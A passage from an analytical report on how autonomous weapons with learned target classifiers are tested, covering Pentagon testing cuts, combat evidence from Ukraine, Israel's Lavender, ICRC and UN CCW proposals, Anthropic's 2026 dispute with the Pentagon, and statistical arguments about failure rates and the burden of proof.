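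DOT&E's annual reports used to give the public some information about how major weapons performed in tests. By 31 July 2026, all the unclassified reports were gone from the office's website, according to the letter from members of the armed services committees. The members asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain why they were removed. The removal makes it harder for people outside government to learn which faults testers found and whether the services fixed them, though it does not mean that testing has stopped.

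### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main argument is speed. In January 2026 he said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can kill people, because soldiers waiting for approval of a counter-drone weapon don't have its protection. The September memo tells commanders to weigh that risk too.

But this argument is stronger against some tests than others. Flying thousands of munitions takes a long time, while the few trials that would probably expose the tractor fault might take an evening. Cutting expert staff removes the people who think of such unusual trials, so an army in a hurry should cut repetitive trials first.

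Hegseth's second reason is redundancy, as the services already run their own operational tests. His 2025 memo estimated that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. But a second layer of officials is valuable because it is independent, while a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass. The members of Congress also wrote that the services were reducing their own testing capacity, which would weaken both layers at once. They complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

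The third reason is that exercises and combat provide better evidence than formal tests. This idea is central to Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026 to create an Autonomous Warfare Command within a year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a planned acquisition process that connects operators with manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the Pentagon would expand or cut systems based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance". They promised not to declare any system ready "on paper".

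MeriTalk noted that the letter did not specify when operational testing would begin. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines for issuing guidance to the forces, talking with Congress and choosing a commander. None of the reported deadlines concerns testing.

### What combat in Ukraine reveals

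Ukraine has gone furthest in using combat to test weapons. In July 2025 its defence-technology organisation, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front, where Ukrainian units would use them and report back. Combat includes conditions that test ranges lack, such as real jamming, unplanned situations and an enemy trying to survive.

The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers itself by satellite navigation, shows how valuable combat evidence can be. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it, but that Russian jamming reduced this to 6 per cent within six weeks. The shell has no learned component, but an enemy can adapt to any weapon. The case also shows how quickly combat evidence goes out of date, a risk that fell on the Ukrainian troops who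 relied on the shell. An army that judged Excalibur on its first week could have ordered more just before it became largely ineffective.

Success in combat can be just as specific to its circumstances. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Tan reports that operators selected the final target groups, while onboard software could adjust a drone's path after it lost its radio signal and guide it to the target. Parked military aircraft are large and distinctive, and stand on bases where few civilians go. The operation is good evidence that such drones can hit aircraft on an airfield, but not that they can tell a tank from a tractor on a farm.

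Much less is known about weapons that choose their own targets. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but there are no public figures for how often it chooses the wrong target. Records of combat can also be poor, as in an earlier case in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report said that Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have been used there without a data connection to an operator, against retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this.

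Combat also reveals misses more readily than hits on the wrong target. Troops soon notice when a munition misses a tank, because the tank keeps firing, but they may never learn that a munition hit a tractor. Suppose that, in 100 launches each, munition A hits 80 tanks and 10 tractors, while munition B hits 70 tanks and 1 tractor. If nobody checks the wreckage, A will appear to have 90 successes and B 71, so a competition based on combat performance would expand the use of A. This is reward hacking by selection, because the measure counts a hit on any vehicle as a success.

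Independent checks would help, but people would die before the checks revealed a problem. Suppose the munition attacks a tractor in 1 launch out of 40, and the army examines a random 1 in 10 of the places it hits. On average, the army would discover the first such attack after 400 launches, by which time the munition would have attacked ten tractors. The soldiers who launch a new weapon accept some risk in return for a possible advantage, but the farmers get no such advantage and have no say. No test range would be allowed to expose them to the same danger.

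Combat evidence is therefore a valuable addition to testing, particularly for jamming and countermeasures, but a poor substitute for it. An army needs tests on civilian vehicles to show that its weapons are safe enough before it compares them in combat.

### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I. It has published the testing rules in JSP 936 and an account of how it reviews weapons, and it has convened a forum where states discuss their reviews. But it does not routinely publish reviews of individual weapons, so outsiders cannot check how well projects follow the rules.

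China and Russia are also parties, so Article 36 binds them. Neither country appears to have made public a test record or legal review for any learning-based weapon. China told the United Nations talks in 2022 that weapons that learn to exceed human expectations would be unacceptable, but it has not explained how its testers would detect one. Either country may be doing tests that it keeps secret.

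Israel has not joined the protocol, though it has described its review process to other states. It has long experience with autonomous weapons that do not learn, such as its Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and attacks radars by itself. There is little public information about how Israel tests learned components, and the most detailed account concerns software that recommended targets to people.

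In April 2024 the magazine +972 cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its widespread use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that the system was right in 90 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

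If the account is accurate, the test was statistically adequate. A random sample of 300 would measure a 90 per cent accuracy rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The serious problem was the standard for passing, because a 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

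## Should weapons that cannot be tested well enough be prohibited?

States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether a weapon that nobody can test thoroughly needs an additional rule. Some governments want to rely on existing law and their own testing, while others want a treaty that prohibits the least predictable weapons and restricts the rest. Some researchers prefer technical standards that experts can revise as the technology changes.

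### Existing law and national testing

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report from March 2026. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon, as well as weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target. If a munition's classifier cannot tell tanks from tractors, using it among farms is already unlawful, and a state can discover this flaw by testing. A treaty might add little except a definition that new technology would soon make outdated.

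American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that this approach relies on testing, operator training and robust design instead of direct human control over every attack. It is practical when events move too fast for people, or when there are too many drones to supervise one by one.

Russia made a stronger claim in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the UN talks take place. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye likewise insisted that the references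 to human judgement in the text under discussion create no new legal standard.

The weakness of this position is that each state decides whether its own tests, which it rarely publishes, are good enough.

### Comparison with human error

The best argument against a ban is that people make terrible mistakes too. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a nearby building they believed the Taliban held, and killed 42 people. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes than people do, prohibiting it would lead to more civilian deaths. Soldiers who had to do the weapon's job themselves could also die.

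Comparing a weapon with soldiers can also make testing much easier. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong vehicle in 1 attack out of 50. Testers would need 149 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the hypothetical loitering munition does better. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 such trials.

But a lower failure rate does not guarantee less harm. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 attack out of 100, half as often as soldiers do, but is so cheap that the army makes 2,000 attacks instead of 500. Wrongful attacks then rise from 10 to 20. If the munition replaces unguided artillery instead, it may still reduce harm despite the extra attacks. The munition must therefore be compared with whatever the army would otherwise do, which could include using the same munition with an operator approving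 each attack.

The comparison also has to test soldiers and the munition in the same conditions. The munition might beat soldiers at noon and do far worse at dusk, and its average could still be better than theirs. An army could make a fair comparison by showing soldiers and the classifier the same recordings. Until somebody publishes such results, it is reasonable to hope that learned weapons make fewer mistakes than people at some tasks, but it is not established.

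### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. The ICRC regards this as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It also wants two rules that go beyond existing law:

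- No state should develop or use autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people.
- States should use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The second rule exists because an object's status can change. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a munition arrives. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in the meantime. The rule on people exists because it is difficult to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

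This proposal would not ban all autonomous weapons, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues place the ICRC among those who want such a ban. It could still allow defences against incoming missiles, which provide one of the strongest arguments for autonomy. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also combines a ban on some weapons with restrictions on others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Colijn and Podar's conclusion that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons would support a broader ban, but the experiments they cite do not establish that conclusion.

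The ICRC's limit on targets addresses objects that change status, but not mistakes about what an object is. A munition approved only for tanks formally complies with the limit, yet it will still attack a tractor if its classifier mistakes the tractor for a tank. Protection against that mistake has to come from the rule on anticipating effects, and the ICRC does not say how accurately an army must be able to anticipate them.

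### Rules based on measured behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think both sides rely on terms nobody can measure, such as "meaningful" human control and "appropriate" human judgement. They would require extra oversight for systems that need machine learning to work and that contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions about lethal force. The munition meets both criteria, but an older munition that homes in on radar signals without machine learning does not. Software that recommends targets can meet them even if a person approves each attack. Their examples include Lavender, which would fall outside the UN talks because it does not attack anything itself.

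One proposal is for states to jointly develop performance tests, including thresholds for how well a system must work in unfamiliar conditions. Each government would run the tests with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal secret details. A voluntary standing forum would revise the standards, much as engineers revise internet protocols, because a fixed treaty could quickly go out of date. The proposal would also ban a few uses outright, notably AI control over nuclear launches and AI command of human soldiers.

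A threshold of this kind could catch some serious faults. If it required a classifier to keep at least 90 per cent of its usual accuracy in new places, Shaya's radar networks would fail, because they lost more than three-quarters of their accuracy on new scenes. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues give no numbers, and developers may train their systems to pass any test whose contents they know. A voluntary forum also has the least influence over states that test badly, since they have the most to lose by joining. A treaty could solve part of this problem by requiring its parties to meet standards that a technical forum keeps up to date.

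### Testing as a moral duty

Regan and Davidovic's *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) approaches the question through the ethics of preparing for war. They accept that a state may develop weapons that use AI, because it has to protect its people. But they argue that before deploying such a weapon, the state must test it rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. A state that skips these steps exposes innocent people to a risk it could have reduced.

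Regan and Davidovic also argue that a state has a duty not to frighten its rivals into skipping the same steps. AI is hard to observe from outside because it is software, so states may assume the worst about each other and rush their own weapons into service. They recommend avoiding talk of an arms race, publishing how testing works and perhaps letting outsiders observe it. By this reasoning, removing the American test office's public reports could make other countries less careful too.

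It is less clear what follows if no feasible test is rigorous enough. Regan and Davidovic describe the range of situations to test as "immense, if not infinite", and concede that states may have to accept some risk of failure. They suggest designing weapons to fail without causing harm and introducing them gradually, the way hospitals give junior doctors more independence over time. A military might first use the munition against warships far from civilian traffic, then against tanks in an evacuated area, and only much later over working farms. In effect, this prohibits each use until the evidence supports it. Regan and Davidovic do not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two governments could accept the same duty and approve very different weapons.

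### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered the model too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

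The Pentagon mostly disputed Anthropic's right to decide how its technology was used, rather than its assessment of reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael urged the company to "cross the Rubicon" and let the department make that decision. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The department ended a contract worth an estimated $200 million and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked most of that measure in March and ruled it illegal in August, but an appeals court left a separate designation in force. These decisions did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons.

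Anthropic knows its models well, but Amodei's statement included neither a failure rate nor a threshold that a model would have to meet. The company also benefits from a reputation for caution. Its claim concerned large general-purpose models and is little evidence about a small classifier that recognises tanks. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private supplier should not set a country's defence policy. But permitting all lawful uses does not resolve the technical objection, because whether a use is lawful can depend on how often the system fails.

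### The UN text and the November conference

The UN's expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It states that states should learn a weapon's capabilities and limits by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The word "should" makes this advice rather than a duty. The draft also includes a provision for states to prevent real-time machine learning from significantly changing a weapon's mission without human intervention, which would restrict learning in service.

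A more demanding draft from July 2026 called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, according to the ICRC. But Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text the group adopted in early September no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or the design and development of weapons. It blamed the change on states including Russia and the United States.

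Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also noticed the changes. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript. The group's chair stressed that the adopted text still rests on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. For learned components, losing the references to design and development may matter most, because built-in faults arise during development.

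The CCW's review conference took up the text in November. By then, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties supported negotiating binding rules, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Early on 21 November, the parties gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

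The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, as Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The mandate does not require states to change how they test their weapons in the meantime. The expert group's chair had warned in March that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the CCW failed. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

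### Does the limit of testing justify a ban?

Testing cannot prove that a learned component has no built-in faults, but this alone does not justify prohibiting weapons with learned components. A ban on that ground assumes that nobody should use a weapon that may contain such a fault. The same rule would exclude the F-22, whose testers missed its date-line fault, and human soldiers, whom no army can test in every situation. However, faults in learned components are harder to trace than ordinary software faults, and they spread across a fleet more easily than human mistakes. These differences justify more caution, but how much depends on what a fault could do.

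Let N be the number of attacks, p the probability that an attack is wrongful, and d the largest number of civilians that one wrongful attack could kill. The expected number of civilian deaths is then at most

N × p × d

Testing provides evidence about p, the probability that the classifier is wrong. Limits on numbers, place and time reduce N and d whatever p is, so a cautious official can ask what would happen if the classifier were wrong every time (p = 1).

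| Use | Wrongful attacks on civilians if the classifier is always wrong | Does approval depend on a low failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting submarines in a closed area without civilian vessels | None | No, as far as civilians are concerned |
| 20 munitions over sparsely populated farmland | Up to 20 | Partly |
| 5,000 munitions over a city | Up to 5,000 | Almost entirely |

For the submarines, uncertainty about the classifier is a reason to enforce the boundary of the area. Approval for use over the city would depend on a very low failure rate in conditions that no test can reproduce, and testing supports that kind of claim least well. The limits of testing therefore justify prohibiting some uses and restricting others, but not banning every weapon that learns. They also support the ICRC's rule against targeting people, at least until someone can show that a machine recognises surrender.

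Supporters of a wider ban can reply that limits on use won't be kept in a war. A commander under pressure can enlarge the search area with a few keystrokes, and an armed group that copies the weapon may set no limits at all. The ICRC similarly points to how people have modified and misused other weapons. This argument for a wider ban is better than the argument from testing, because it would apply even to a weapon with an excellent classifier.

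Opponents can answer that a ban would be just as fragile. Whether a drone needs permission to attack depends on its software, which inspectors cannot see from outside, so a state that obeyed the ban could face another state that cheated. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, which suggests that states give up bans when they feel endangered. But most of the law of war works without inspections and still influences the armies that accept it. The difficulty of enforcing a ban weakens the case for one, but it does not show that existing rules are enough.

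### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Tests usually leave some doubt about a weapon, so a decision often depends on who has to remove that doubt. Let q be the probability that the munition has a serious fault, B the benefit of fielding it if it is sound, and H the harm if it is not. Fielding it is worthwhile, on average, only if (1 − q) × B is greater than q × H, which means

q < B / (B + H)

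If the harm would be nine times the benefit, q, the chance of the fault, has to be below 10 per cent to justify using the munition. For reviewers who began at even odds, the 2,995 midday trials left a 46 per cent chance of the tractor fault, so on that evidence the munition should stay in storage. The five low-sun trials left a 3 per cent chance, which rules out this fault for practical purposes but does not rule out other faults.

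The American argument about the harm done by delay fits the same formula. For a ship's last defence against an incoming missile, far from civilian traffic, the benefit might be nine times the harm. Fielding the weapon would then make sense unless the probability of a serious fault exceeded 90 per cent. It is reasonable to demand much less proof for such a weapon than for one that hunts vehicles among farms. However, the formula is too permissive in one respect, because it lets a benefit to the military offset harm to civilians who never accepted the risk.

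The state that fields the weapon should have to show that it has met the standard, whatever that standard is. That state has the weapon, the training data and the record of failed versions, and it can pay for more trials. If critics had to prove that a weapon was faulty, a state could get it approved just by keeping it secret. American policy already requires "sufficient confidence" before fielding, which in principle puts the burden on the programme, but this has little effect unless someone outside the programme can examine the evidence and refuse approval.

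### What would count as predictable?

An artillery crew can't predict exactly where a shell will land, but thousands of earlier firings show how widely shells scatter. Commanders accept this uncertainty because they can keep the whole area of scatter away from civilians. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, when, or where. That uncertainty could also be acceptable if tests showed how often the weapon chose the wrong target and the error rate stayed the same in use.

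With a built-in fault, the figure may not hold, and a threshold for the average would miss a rare condition such as the tractor in low sun. A stricter definition would set a maximum failure rate τ and require

p(c) ≤ τ

for every condition c in the operating envelope. With τ at 1 in 100, the classifier passes on average but fails in low sun.

This definition also shows how much testing a wide operating envelope requires. The munition's data requirement listed 432 combinations of vehicle, ground, sun and camera angle. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each combination, testers would need 299 trials without a failure, or 129,168 trials altogether. At $50,000 per munition, live trials would cost about $6.5 billion. If the makers restricted the munition to one kind of ground, one height of the sun and one camera angle, only 12 combinations would remain, and testers would need 3,588 trials.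 They could run most of these with photographs and use live flights to check that the photographs were realistic.

Choosing τ is partly a moral decision, but it need not be arbitrary. The failure rate of trained soldiers in the same conditions is a sensible upper limit for τ, and a weapon that an army will launch in much greater numbers should have to fail less often. Testers would also have to search for conditions missing from the list.

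Testing will still leave out some conditions. Regan and Davidovic draw on Roff and Danks's distinction between trusting a machine because it has behaved predictably and trusting a soldier in an unforeseen situation because people know something about the soldier's values. People can't trust a classifier on the basis of its values, so it should be approved only for the conditions in which it has been tested.
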